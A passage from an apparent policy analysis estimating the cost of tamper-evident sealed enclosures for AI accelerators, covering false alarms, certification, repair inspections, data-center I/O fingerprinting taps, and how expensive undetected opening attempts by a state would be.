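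| 1% | 1,000 | $55 million | $108 million |

The totals would be the same if these rates were per tray and each alarm destroyed all four accelerators in the tray, because there are a quarter as many trays as accelerators. The chip price may be too low. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese summary of Bernstein's estimate, lists the accelerators' attached memory separately at $1.09 million per rack, which would add about $15,000 to each chip.

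At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a year, false alarms would use up half to all of the 5 percent allowance over five years. At 0.1 percent they would be a minor expense, but to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below that, a manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a single alarm. Most of them could contain heaters instead of real accelerators.

An alarm that only erased the key would cost much less. Even if 1 percent of these alarms went off each year, they would add at most 1,000 supervised openings to the 5,000 for repairs.

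### Adding up a sealed tray

The table combines these costs for 100,000 Rubin accelerators in trays of four, over five years. Most of the assumptions are not based on published data, so the total is only a rough estimate.

| Cost | Assumption | Share of hardware price |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring electronics | 36 monitors per tray | 0.1% |
| Design and certification | $100 million in total | 0.9% |
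| Trial running before sealing | Four weeks | 1.5% |
| Extra trays during repairs | Two weeks per repair | 0.8% |
| Inspectors at repairs | $10 million a year | 0.5% |
| False alarms | 0.1% a year, one chip each | 0.3% |
| Lost performance | None if the links already have encryption | 0–3% |
| Envelopes and assembly | No published figure | Unknown |

Without the last two rows, the total is about 4 percent. A 5 percent allowance would leave roughly $4,000 per tray for envelopes and assembly. Each tray would need about two envelopes in five years, the original and a replacement after a repair, so each could cost about $2,000 to make and fit. If encryption also reduced performance by 3 percent, the total would exceed 5 percent but stay well below 20 percent.

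Some of this money could go to protection around the whole cluster instead. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The taps record a hash of all the traffic, which an inspector can later check against the work the owner declared. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The taps would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but they would not directly stop the work. Somebody would also still have to guard the building against hidden connections.

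### What the money buys

Five percent of the price of 100,000 Rubin accelerators is about $540 million. In return, the enclosures should make each accelerator more expensive to open without detection. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate.

The expense of opening enclosures may not be enough to deter a state. Suppose a laboratory had perfected its method and could open each tray for $10,000. Opening 2,500 trays, which hold 10,000 accelerators, would cost $25 million, while the hardware is worth about $1.1 billion.

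Failed attempts could matter more than the laboratory's bill. If one attempt in ten set off the tamper response, the owner would ruin or have to surrender about 280 trays to open 2,500. At $430,000 each, those trays would cost $120 million. The losses would also stand out if the false alarm rate were 0.1 percent, because false alarms would disable only about 25 of the 25,000 trays a year. If one attempt in 100 failed, the owner would lose about 25 trays, few enough to hide among the 250 false alarms expected at a rate of 1 percent. A buyer would therefore need to know how often a skilled team fails to open a sealed accelerator undetected to judge whether the accelerators are worth their price, and nobody has published that number.
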